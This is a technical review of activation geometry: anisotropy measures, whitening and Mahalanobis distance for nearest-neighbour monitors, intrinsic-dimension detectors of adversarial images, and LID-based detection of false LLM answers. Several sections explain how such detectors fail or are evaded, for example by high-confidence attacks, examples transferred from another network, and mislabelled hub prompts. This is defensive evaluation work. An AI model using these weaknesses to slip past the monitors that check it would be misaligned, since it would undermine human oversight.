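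Hubs can distort a monitor that judges a prompt by its neighbors. If a mislabeled prompt is a hub, its wrong label affects a large share of the monitor's verdicts. Reference prompts that appear on no nearest-neighbor list have almost no effect on the verdicts. Counting how many lists each activation appears on reveals both problems before deployment.

Cosine similarity adds another source of hubs. If all activations share a large offset from the origin, those most closely aligned with the offset have the highest average cosine similarity to the others.

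### Measures of anisotropy

The usual measure of such an offset is the *mean cosine* between randomly chosen pairs of activations. It is near 0 if activations point evenly in all directions and near 1 if they point roughly the same way. For vectors scaled to length 1, the mean cosine over a large set equals the squared length of their average, so it depends on where the cloud of activations lies relative to the origin and only indirectly on the cloud's shape.

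The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are nearly parallel. Their dot product is 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. The distance between the two vectors is 2 both before and after the subtraction.

The *participation ratio* measures the cloud's shape. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances of the activations along their d principal components,

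participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

When n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is n²/n = n. For two directions with variances 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2. The variances measure spread around the mean, so the offset doesn't affect the ratio.

*IsoScore*, which William Rudman and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares the same variances with the ideal case in which all are equal. It scales the list of d variances to length √d, measures how far the list is from d ones, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. The algebra reduces to

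IsoScore = (participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1).

For a fixed number of coordinates, the participation ratio and IsoScore therefore always rank datasets in the same order, but they can rank models of different widths differently. For example, a participation ratio of 50 among 768 coordinates gives an IsoScore of 0.064, while a ratio of 100 among 8,192 coordinates gives 0.012. The second model uses more directions but a smaller fraction of those available.

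Many recent papers instead report *effective rank*, which is exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each singular value's share of their total. For centered data, singular values are proportional to standard deviations. The example with variances 9 and 1 has standard deviations 3 and 1, which give an effective rank of 1.75. Its participation ratio is lower, at 1.2, because squaring gives the largest direction more weight. If the data isn't centered, the mean offset also counts as a direction, often the largest.

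Mean cosine and participation ratio can lead to opposite conclusions about anisotropy. The points (9, 0), (11, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a mean cosine of 0.99, which suggests extreme anisotropy. But their variance is the same in both directions, so the participation ratio is 2 and IsoScore is 1, the highest possible values. A cloud centered on the origin and 100 times as wide as it is tall has a mean cosine of 0 and a participation ratio of 1.0002, almost the lowest possible.

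Language models with the same mean cosine can differ greatly in how many dimensions their representations vary along. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared 21 language models. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both had a mean cosine of 0.99 at the layers examined, but accounting for 98% of the variance took 3,477 principal components in OPT-6.7B and only 2 in Qwen3-8B.

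The length of the mean vector, another common statistic, is misleading on its own because doubling every embedding would double it without changing any angle. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports this length for the token embeddings of six models and describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, leaving SmolLM2-135M aside. GPT-OSS-120B had a mean vector of length 22 but a mean cosine of 0.05, while SmolLM2-135M had a length of 2.2 and a mean cosine of 0.45. Dividing the length of the mean vector by the typical length of the embeddings would fix the problem.

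### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

Mean cosine became the standard measure after *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) applied it to the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In nearly every layer, the vectors of random words lay in a narrow cone. Their mean cosine in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore compared each similarity with the average for random words. Two uses of a word with a cosine of 0.95 are much more alike than random words if that average is 0, but less alike than random words if it is 0.99.

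The cone depended on very few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel (*All Bark and No Bite*, 2021) could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. In layers 10 and 11 of the model XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the mean cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the largest contributor had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

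A large coordinate disturbs neighborhoods mainly when its value varies a lot between tokens. If the value is nearly the same for every token, it raises all cosines together and leaves their order mostly intact. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate and checked how well the remaining 767 predicted the original cosines. In the last layer of XLNet, the remaining coordinates explained under 3% of the variance, so the removed one had largely determined which tokens looked similar. Dominant coordinates like this one tracked a token's position and punctuation, and setting them to zero changed the models' predictions far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

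*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a more extreme counterpart in current Llama and Qwen models, where only the intermediate layers contain *massive activations*, values often several orders of magnitude above the typical scale. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that in models where these activations are strong, the mean vector concentrates on the same coordinates.

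Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, tracked the mean activation through the training of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that it generally grew relative to the typical length of an activation. In deep layers, the mean's share of the squared size of the median entry among the largest 0.1% rose from negligible early in training to about 95% late in training. Subtracting the mean therefore removes most of the extreme values. Cao and colleagues also found a cosine near 0.99 between the mean and the leading direction of the activation matrix. This is less surprising given that they did not center the matrix, because a large enough mean automatically becomes the leading direction of an uncentered matrix.

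### Attention and other causes

An early explanation for anisotropy was that rare tokens cause it. During training, a language model lowers the score of every token that does not come next. A rare token hardly ever comes next, so its vector keeps moving in much the same direction, and the shared offset grows. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that read characters or bytes, which should be much less affected by rare tokens. All of them had substantial anisotropy in at least one layer, and so did most transformers for speech and images. Most convolutional image networks, which generally don't use attention, had little.

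Godey and colleagues proposed that attention causes anisotropy. An attention module compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. Over BERT's training checkpoints, the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions while attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. A shared offset makes query–key products larger, which makes sharp attention easier to achieve.

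*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) shows that the large Pythia models, which are transformers, have isotropic embedding spaces, and that training tuned their final normalization layer toward isotropy. This counterexample refutes the claim that attention makes anisotropy inevitable, though attention could still push toward it.

A comparison across architectures supports that weaker claim. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared transformers with state-space models such as Mamba, which carry information forward in a compact running state instead of using attention. A single direction held much more of the variance in the transformers, including Pythia, than in the state-space models. In Jamba2, which mixes both designs, that direction's share jumped after each attention layer and then declined steadily through the following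 Mamba layers. Attention layers seem to create the imbalance, and other layers can reduce it.

Local neighborhoods differed much less. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the ten nearest neighbors of each of 10,000 tokens in both kinds of model and found high overlap at matching depths. This overlap appeared after about 4% of Pythia's training, while the measures of overall anisotropy took about 25% to settle. One model can therefore be far more anisotropic than another and still place similar tokens next to each other. This makes a single anisotropy score for a layer a poor substitute for measuring neighborhoods.

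Token frequency and training settings also affect anisotropy. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue that training strengthens directions in which activations already vary. For ten models, they identified the main directions of variation early in training and measured how much of the gradient's energy fell along them. Early on, these directions often received at least ten times as much energy as the same number of directions outside them. The imbalance usually shrank later in training and was weaker in the EuroBERT models, where token frequency also had less effect. They measured anisotropy in gradients, so their results make this feedback plausible but don't show that blocking it would keep activations isotropic.

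In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models under varied settings. Larger batches raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns final activations into scores for the next token, and weaker weight decay lowered that rank. But the final-layer activations changed little, so a result about a model's weights may not apply to its activations.

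Fine-tuning can also change activations abruptly. Holmström and colleagues found that instruction tuning the small model BLOOM-560M cut the number of components needed to explain 98% of the variance from 20 to 2 at the layer where its representations of different languages overlapped most. A monitor's reference set therefore needs fresh activations after any fine-tuning.

### Whether anisotropy does harm

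The case that anisotropy is harmful is strongest for methods that use raw similarities or low-precision numbers. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosines matched human judgments of word similarity better after they rescaled every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rescaling also removed the apparent decline in quality in later layers. Cao and colleagues trained models with four-bit numbers, a format in which a few huge values leave little precision for the rest. Handling the mean separately kept the loss within 1.19% of 16-bit training, compared with 2.05% for an existing method that smooths outliers.

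There is much less evidence that anisotropy makes a model worse at its tasks. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, the best models tended to have a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones. Neither mean cosine nor a separate isotropy measure reliably predicted performance. Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned models on English tasks and tested them in other languages. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both had a mean cosine of 0.99, but Qwen3-8B averaged 0.67 on these tests and OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English, averaged 0.41. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that highly anisotropic word representations in Llama models did not necessarily hurt performance on supervised tasks.

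Raw cosine similarities can remain useful even when they are all close together, because their order can still carry information. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) found such closely spaced similarities between activations, but could still use them to search 1,000 recordings for spoken words. On average, 54.7% of the top ten results contained the word, compared with 16.8% for a standard set of acoustic features.

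These results are consistent with each other if anisotropy mainly harms tools that cannot adjust to it. A linear probe can adjust because its score is w · x + b. Shifting every activation by a fixed vector changes the score by a constant, which training can offset by changing b. If one coordinate is 1,000 times too large, training can make its weight 1,000 times smaller, although a penalty on large weights makes the solution depend somewhat on scale. A nearest-neighbor detector has no weights to adjust, so its builder has to choose the scaling.

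Reducing the number of dimensions before measuring overlap can make matters worse. Holmström and colleagues examined a method that keeps the principal components holding 98% of the variance and then measures how much languages overlap. In the most anisotropic models, this left two components. At the affected layers, a probe could identify the language only at chance level from those two components, but with 96–99% accuracy from the discarded directions. The measured overlap was strong because the method had removed the information that distinguished the languages.

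### Centering, whitening and Mahalanobis distance

*Centering* subtracts the mean activation from every activation. This doesn't change Euclidean distances, because the mean cancels: (x − μ) − (y − μ) = x − y. LOF scores and LID estimates computed from those distances therefore stay the same too. Only angle-based measures change, and sometimes only slightly. Holmström and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how often a token's five nearest neighbors by cosine include other languages, and centering changed the score by only 0.003 on average. The neighbors of individual tokens could still have changed more than this average suggests.

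*Whitening* goes further and rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix, whose entries record how coordinates vary together, whitening replaces x with Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). *Mahalanobis distance* is the Euclidean distance between points after this step:

D(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y) = Σᵢ (difference along component i)² / λᵢ.

Replacing y with the mean gives the distance from the center of the data, a common anomaly score. Weighting by covariance is also useful beyond single activations, such as for comparing the directions of two probes.

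Mahalanobis distance can give a point different nearest neighbors than Euclidean distance does. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. Activation A differs from x by 10 along the first direction, and B differs from x by 3 along the second. B is nearer to x in Euclidean distance (3 versus 10), but A is nearer in Mahalanobis distance (1 versus 3), because A is one standard deviation from x along the first direction and B is three standard deviations from x along the second.

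The choice of data for estimating Σ also matters. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used a general collection of text to whiten activations for specific kinds of fact, such as occupations or capital cities. Whitening each kind separately would have given them the same round shape and erased the differences under study. Similarly, a monitor that separately whitens activations from harmful and harmless prompts removes any difference in how the two groups spread.

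Whitening amplifies noise when many directions have little variance and carry no useful information. Suppose 5 directions carry the signal, each with variance 1, and 1,000 others contain only noise, each with variance 0.0001. The expected squared distance between two random activations is twice the total variance, so the signal contributes 10 and the noise 0.2. Whitening gives every direction variance 1, which raises the noise's contribution to 2,000 and leaves the signal's at 10. Noise now makes up 99.5% of the squared distance instead of 2%, so it largely determines which activations are neighbors. IsoScore still rises to its maximum of 1, so perfect isotropy is not a sensible goal in itself. Whitening also makes distances more nearly equal, which makes hubs more likely and raises LID estimates.

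Having too few reference points causes a related problem. With 1,000 activations of 4,096 coordinates each, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, so Σ has no inverse. Even 8,192 activations are too few. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances would range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening would then stretch the directions with the lowest estimates more than threefold because of sampling noise alone.

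One remedy is to add a constant ε to every variance before dividing, which limits how much whitening can stretch a direction. Another is partial whitening, which uses Σ^(−α/2) with α between 0 and 1. Dropping the low-variance directions is riskier, because Holmström and colleagues found almost all the information about language in those directions. Variance alone cannot separate noise from signal, so any choice of ε, α or cut-off needs to be tested on labeled examples of what the monitor is meant to detect.

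## Detecting adversarial images by local dimension

An attacker might change each pixel of a cat photograph by at most 3%, too little for most people to notice, and cause a classifier to confidently label it a truck. Ma and colleagues argued that such adversarial examples have a higher local intrinsic dimension (LID) than ordinary images, but later tests supported only a much narrower claim.

### Why an altered image might have a higher LID

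A 32-by-32 color image has 3,072 pixel values. Most random choices of those values look like static, and natural images vary in far fewer directions. An attacker can change every value independently, so an altered image will almost certainly fall slightly outside the region that natural images occupy.

Classifiers also handle changes in those outside directions poorly, because their training images do not vary along them. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* argues that attacks people cannot see result naturally from the gap between the number of coordinates and the data's intrinsic dimension. For two-layer networks, it proves that this gap makes a model trained on clean data more vulnerable to changes in the outside directions.

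A simple example shows why leaving the region raises the estimated LID. Suppose reference points lie evenly on a flat sheet, and we estimate the LID at a point on the sheet using all the reference points within distance 1. The Levina–Bickel estimate is about 2. If we lift the point off the sheet and keep the same neighbors, each neighbor is at least as far away as the height of the lift, so the distances become more nearly equal and the estimate rises. It is 2.1 at a height of 0.1, 3.3 at 0.5, 6.5 at 1 and 19 at 2. The reference points are still on a two-dimensional sheet, so the higher estimate reflects the lifted point's distance from the sheet, relative to the size of the neighborhood.

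Ma and colleagues add that an adversarial image's neighbors probably come from more than one region of natural images. Together, these neighbors span more dimensions than any one region does.

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, derived upper and lower bounds on the LID of an altered image. If the attack moves the image a distance d, and a reference image lies at distance y from its new position, both bounds are close to

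log(F(y) / F(d)) / log(y / d),

where F(r) is the share of the data within distance r of the new position. The denominator shrinks as d approaches y, but so does the numerator, so the formula alone does not guarantee that LID rises with the size of the change.

The main support is an experiment on 50 handwritten digits from MNIST and 50 small photographs from CIFAR-10. The estimated LID and both bounds rose as the images moved farther in the direction of an attack. But the largest changes were 2.5 times an image's distance to its 50th or 500th nearest neighbor, which is far more than an attacker could make unnoticed. The bounds were numerically unstable for very small changes. They also do not involve the classifier, so they cannot explain why a harmful change would raise LID more than a harmless one of the same size.

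### Dimension and vulnerability

Classifiers that copy the label of the nearest stored example become easier to fool as the LID around the unaltered point rises, according to a theoretical analysis in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to searches that return the stored items most similar to a query.

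Suppose an attacker wants to turn a query's 100th-nearest neighbor into its nearest. If the LID at the query is m, the number of neighbors within distance r grows as r^m. The neighbor of rank j is therefore at about (j/k)^(1/m) times the distance of the neighbor of rank k. To move from rank k to rank j, a point has to travel toward the query by a fraction of its distance equal to about

1 − (j/k)^(1/m).

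To go from 100th-nearest neighbor to nearest, a point must move 90% of its original distance when the local dimension m is 2, 21% when m is 20, and 9% when m is 50. In high dimensions the neighbors are almost equally far away, so a small move changes their order.

The theorem assumes that distances from the query are independent draws from one distribution, that this distribution follows a power law near zero, and that the dataset grows without limit. It also assumes the attacker can move the point in a straight line toward the query. An attacker who can only change pixels may find that no image produces the required activation. The theorem is about neighbor rankings, so applying it to neural networks requires a further argument.

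*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) corrected the theorem's claim that any change larger than the predicted size is certain to succeed. Because neighbor distances are random, success is only probable. In a very large dataset, a change of exactly the predicted size moves the 100th neighbor into first place 37% of the time. Furon's corrected model closely fitted measurements on six large datasets. It fitted three of them less well when the target was first place, probably because near-copies of the query were much closer than its other neighbors.

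This theory predicts that normal images with a high LID are easier to attack, but it does not imply that altered images have a high LID. The predicted pattern would make detection harder, because a detector that flags high-LID images would flag those normal images even when unaltered. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that researchers rarely test the assumptions behind geometric theories of adversarial vulnerability.

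### The 2018 detector

Ma and colleagues trained their detector in five steps:

1. Take a minibatch of 100 normal images that the network classifies correctly. Make an adversarial copy of each, and a noisy copy with a random change of the same size.
2. Run all the images through the network and record their activations at every layer.
3. At each layer, find each image's nearest neighbors among the 100 normal images and compute its LID from their distances. The number of neighbors was 20 or 30, depending on the dataset.
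4. Collect the LID values into a list for each image, with one value per layer. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers, counting the input and operations such as pooling.
5. Train a logistic regression to separate the adversarial copies from the normal and noisy ones.

To check a new image, the detector computes the same list using a minibatch of normal training images. The noisy copies serve as a control for whether any change to an image raises LID. At the network's output layer, their LID was almost the same as that of normal images, while adversarial images had higher LID. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses a similar control for speech, comparing adversarial and harmless noise of matched strength.

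The tests used five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The fast gradient method (FGM) changes the image in one step along the gradient. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, and either stops when the label changes (BIM-a) or continues for a fixed number of steps (BIM-b). JSMA changes a few influential pixels. The optimization attack (Opt) looks for a very small change that produces a wrong label.

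The strongest baseline combined kernel density, a smoothed measure of neighborhood density, with the variation in the network's predictions when random parts of the network were switched off. The table gives the LID detector's AUROC, with the combined baseline's in parentheses.

| Dataset | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 (0.82) | 1.00 (0.99) | 1.00 (0.99) | 0.92 (0.90) | 0.99 (0.95) |
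| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 (0.70) | 0.83 (0.81) | 1.00 (0.99) | 0.96 (0.89) | 0.99 (0.94) |
| SVHN | 0.98 (0.87) | 0.88 (0.84) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.95 (0.93) | 0.98 (0.91) |

The LID detector did best in all 15 comparisons, though in several the margin was under 0.02. A detector trained only on FGM images from CIFAR-10 scored between 0.82 and 0.93 on the other four attacks, which suggests that different attacks have similar effects on local geometry.

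On CIFAR-10, the LID of Opt images became distinguishable only in the last layers, most clearly at the output. This fits the geometry of the lifted point. The 20 nearest neighbors among 100 random images span a very wide neighborhood, and a barely visible change to an image is small compared with that width until the network amplifies it.

The wide neighborhood also means the estimate probably reflects how the classes are arranged. A minibatch of 100 images from ten classes has about ten of each, so an image's 20 nearest neighbors must include many from other classes. At the output layer, a typical normal image might be 0.1 from the ten images of its own class and 1.4 from the rest, which gives an estimated LID of 0.7. An image whose output is split evenly between two classes is about 0.7 from all 20 images of those classes. If those distances range from 0.65 to 0.75, its estimated LID is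 about 14. An altered image that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class would have an estimate near 0.7, like a normal image. If this explanation is right, the output-layer score mostly measures how close an image is to a border between classes.

Ma and colleagues presented LID as a way to characterize adversarial examples, and said that a pure defense would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. They ran the attacks at default settings and did not claim that these were the strongest possible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported that the detector judged 97% of adversarial images benign when the network misclassified them with high confidence, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

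### Confident attacks and borrowed examples

Opt has a confidence setting, which determines how far the network's score for the wrong label must exceed its scores for the other labels before the attack stops. Ma and colleagues used a setting of 0, so the attack could stop as soon as the label changed. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) tested settings from 0 to 40 on 1,000 images from each of two datasets. It trained a new detector for each setting on examples from the same attack at that setting, which is the best case for the detector. The table gives the AUROC and the percentage of adversarial images detected.

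| Confidence setting | MNIST AUROC | MNIST detected | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 59% | 0.99 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 54% | 0.94 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 37% | 0.83 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.78 | 31% | 0.83 | 43% |
| 40 | 0.82 | 49% | 0.83 | 40% |

The drop between settings 0 and 20 is consistent with the detector responding mainly to borderline images. At a setting of 40 on CIFAR-10, the detector missed 60% of the adversarial images despite a high AUROC of 0.83.

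A related attack called EAD, which penalizes the total change across all pixels, was harder to detect even at low confidence. In one version, the detector caught 43% of EAD's CIFAR-10 images at a confidence setting of 0, about half the rate for Opt. Detection rose to 60% at a setting of 10, then fell again at higher settings.

When Lu and colleagues trained detectors on all five confidence settings together, the detectors did worse. Detection of low-confidence Opt images from CIFAR-10 fell from 89% to under 45%, and no combination of attack, setting and dataset had an AUROC above 0.85. A likely reason is that borderline and confident images have different patterns of LID across layers, and a logistic regression has only one set of weights for both.

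They also tested adversarial images made with a different network, which often fool the target network too. On MNIST at a confidence setting of 40, EAD images made this way fooled the target about 98% of the time, and the detector caught 31% of them. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear evidence that the detector fails. It caught only 1% of the low-confidence Opt images made with another network, but the target still classified 96% of those images correctly, so few of them were successful attacks.

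### multiLID and later detectors

The Levina–Bickel formula sums the logarithms of distance ratios, so different arrangements of neighbors can give nearly the same estimate. For example, the logarithms 0.693, 0.288 and 0.134 have nearly the same sum as three values of 0.372, and both sets give an estimated LID of 2.7. In *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper kept the logarithms separate. Their method, multiLID, gives each image 20 numbers per layer, or 260 for a network with 13 measured layers, and passes them to a random forest, a set of decision trees that can learn rules a logistic regression cannot.

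On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), multiLID had an AUROC of 1.00 against each of the six attacks tested. Plain LID did much worse against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (the attack that Ma and colleagues call Opt), which both search for very small changes. Against these two attacks, its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.56 to 0.66 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The larger number of classes may explain the drop. A minibatch of 100 images has about one image per class from CIFAR-100 and none from most ImageNet classes, so the neighbors no longer show whether an image is near a border between two classes.

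Perfect scores in every test are a reason to check whether something else in the experiment revealed which images were adversarial. In Ma and colleagues' published algorithm, for example, the minibatch of normal images includes the original of each adversarial copy. If the multiLID tests also included the originals, a very short distance to the nearest neighbor could have identified an image as adversarial, because multiLID keeps that distance as a separate feature. A deployed detector would not have the original.

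Each detector in these tests was also trained on a single attack with fixed settings. Lorenz and colleagues wrote that they "do not claim to have solved the actual problem" and examined what happens when the attack changes. For plain LID with logistic regression, a detector trained on FGM images from CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, on every other attack against one of the two networks. Ma and colleagues reported 0.82 to 0.93 for a similar test on their smaller network.

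On ImageNet, some detectors did far worse than chance. One trained on DeepFool images had an AUROC of 0.01 or less on three other attacks, so it ranked nearly every attacked image as more normal than the unaltered ones. The features still separated attacked from unaltered images, but in the opposite direction from DeepFool. A random forest often transferred better. When trained on BIM images, it had an AUROC of about 1.00 on the closely related PGD attack for all datasets. But when trained on FGM images from ImageNet, it scored between 0.35 and 0.63 on the other attacks.

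The features may not be specific to attacks either. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses them to identify AI-generated images, which nobody has altered to fool a classifier.

Even the direction of the effect depends on what researchers measure. *GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of gradients instead of activations, and its detector is based on the hypothesis that adversarial images have a lower dimension than natural ones. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies LID to text.

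Recent papers still describe poor transfer to new conditions as a weakness. *Protego* (2025) states that earlier detectors, including LID, do not generalize well. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) proposes a different detector that matches or exceeds existing ones on CIFAR-10 with simple attacks, but reports that the detector needs more work for harder settings. Good results on CIFAR-10 with FGM or BIM are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work under other conditions.

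### Why robust detection is hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, even though detection seems easier because the detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a system labels a normal image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within distance ε. One could then build a classifier that correctly labels every version within ε/2 without rejecting any.

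The classifier first runs the system on the altered image and, if the system accepts it, uses the system's label. If the system rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the system accepts, and uses the label the system gives that image. The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system must have labeled it correctly.

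The search would take far too long for practical use, but the theorem can be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One of the 12 was a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. Its claimed results implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 10/255 of its range, compared with 59% for the best classifier known at the time.

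The claims could still be true, because unlimited computing time might make classifiers more robust. Tramèr considers this unlikely, since data seems to limit robustness more than computation does. Results for provable defenses, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed, fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% for changes up to 8/255.

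Developers had tested most of the 14 detectors against only a few fixed attacks and treated the results as evidence of robustness to all attacks. The theorem applies only to that broader claim, so a detector can still work well against particular attacks. Tramèr's check requires the rates of missed attacks and false alarms at a chosen threshold, which an AUROC alone does not provide.

### What remains of the original claim

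LID correlates with adversarial alteration for the attacks and settings on which researchers trained the detector, at least on small image datasets. The comparison with noisy copies shows that LID does not simply respond to any change in the pixels. But high LID is not a general property of adversarial inputs. Detection weakened when the network was more confident in the wrong label, when the images came from another network, and when the dataset had more classes. In some transfers between attacks, the ranking reversed.

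These experiments also don't test the verdict claim. Ma and colleagues kept only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so their results cannot show whether LID would reveal an ordinary mistake on an unaltered image, which a reliability flag would also need to detect.

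## Detecting false answers and harmful prompts in language models

False answers and harmful prompts are usually ordinary text, not slightly altered copies of normal inputs, so the reasons for expecting adversarial images to have a high local intrinsic dimension (LID) do not directly apply to them. Researchers have still used dimension to detect both, often with good scores, but what those scores measure is unclear.

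### LID as a sign of a false answer

Yin and colleagues expected false answers to have a higher LID because such answers mix human text with the model's own distribution. To test this, they had two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and HotpotQA test a model's recall, and CoQA and TydiQA supply a passage to answer from. They counted an answer as true if it scored at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much its wording overlaps with the dataset's answer.

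They computed the LID of each answer's last-token activation in three steps:

1. Choose a layer. They added up the LIDs of all the answers at each layer, found the layer with the largest total, and used the one after it. This rule needs no labels, but they added the one-layer shift after seeing that detection on these same datasets peaked slightly later than dimension.
2. Find the answer's 500 nearest neighbors among the other answers and apply the Levina–Bickel formula.
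3. Correct for uneven density. They repeated the estimate with different numbers of neighbors, fitted a curve relating the estimate to the neighborhood's radius, and extended the curve to a radius of zero. For example, if the estimate is 9 at a radius of 10 and 8 at a radius of 20, a straight line gives a corrected LID of 10.

The table shows the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter model when the prompt contained no worked examples. *Semantic entropy* measures the model's uncertainty by sampling ten answers, grouping them by meaning and checking how widely they spread across the groups. The trained classifier is a small neural network fitted to 3,000 labeled activations.

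| Method | CoQA | TydiQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.664 | 0.694 |
| Trained classifier | 0.666 | 0.628 | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.614 |
| LID, uncorrected | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.701 | 0.737 |
| LID, corrected | 0.767 | 0.738 | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.746 |

LID did best on every dataset, and the density correction added little. On the larger model, corrected LID averaged 0.764 and semantic entropy averaged 0.736.

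LID's advantage over semantic entropy almost disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples. On the smaller model, LID scored slightly higher than semantic entropy on both TriviaQA (0.791 versus 0.781) and HotpotQA (0.729 versus 0.728). On the larger model, semantic entropy scored higher on HotpotQA (0.781 versus 0.769). LID still has a practical advantage because it needs one answer per question instead of ten.

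### What the LID score may be measuring

The score may not be very local. Its 500 neighbors make up a quarter of the dataset, and the AUROC kept rising as Yin and colleagues added neighbors, peaking when the neighborhood included nearly every answer. The formula then compares the distance to the farthest answer with the distances to all the others, and it gives high values to an answer far from the rest, as it did for the point lifted off a sheet. The best-performing version of the score may therefore measure how unusual an answer is more than it measures the dimension around it.

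LID could also be detecting hard questions. Each question in this experiment has only one answer, and a model gives more false answers to obscure questions than to easy ones. If obscure questions produce unusual activations, LID will predict errors even if it does not measure falsehood itself. Measuring LID at the end of the question, before the model answers, would show how much of the signal comes from the question.

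The evidence for the mixing explanation is weak. Yin and colleagues found that TriviaQA's own answers had a lower LID than the model's false answers throughout the text. But the reference set also consisted of correct answers from TriviaQA, so the dataset's answers may have had closer neighbors only because they shared a format with the reference set.

In a second test, they gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it write the rest. In all five examples they show, the mixed answer had the highest LID at its last token. However, some of the completions are strange strings, such as "ZIP PER1" for "ZIP fastener", and that alone might raise LID. In one example, the correct answer ("The Popemobile") had a slightly higher final LID than the model's wrong one (6.72 compared with 6.70).

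The experiment may also mislabel correct answers that are long. It labels answers using ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share and usually penalizes extra words. If the dataset's answer is "James Coburn", the reply "The actor was James Coburn, who played Derek Flint" scores about 0.36 and counts as false. LID could then appear to detect errors when it is detecting long answers. Two other labeling rules, one of which used a language model to judge meaning, gave similar results on TriviaQA and CoQA. The labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though length may still have some influence.

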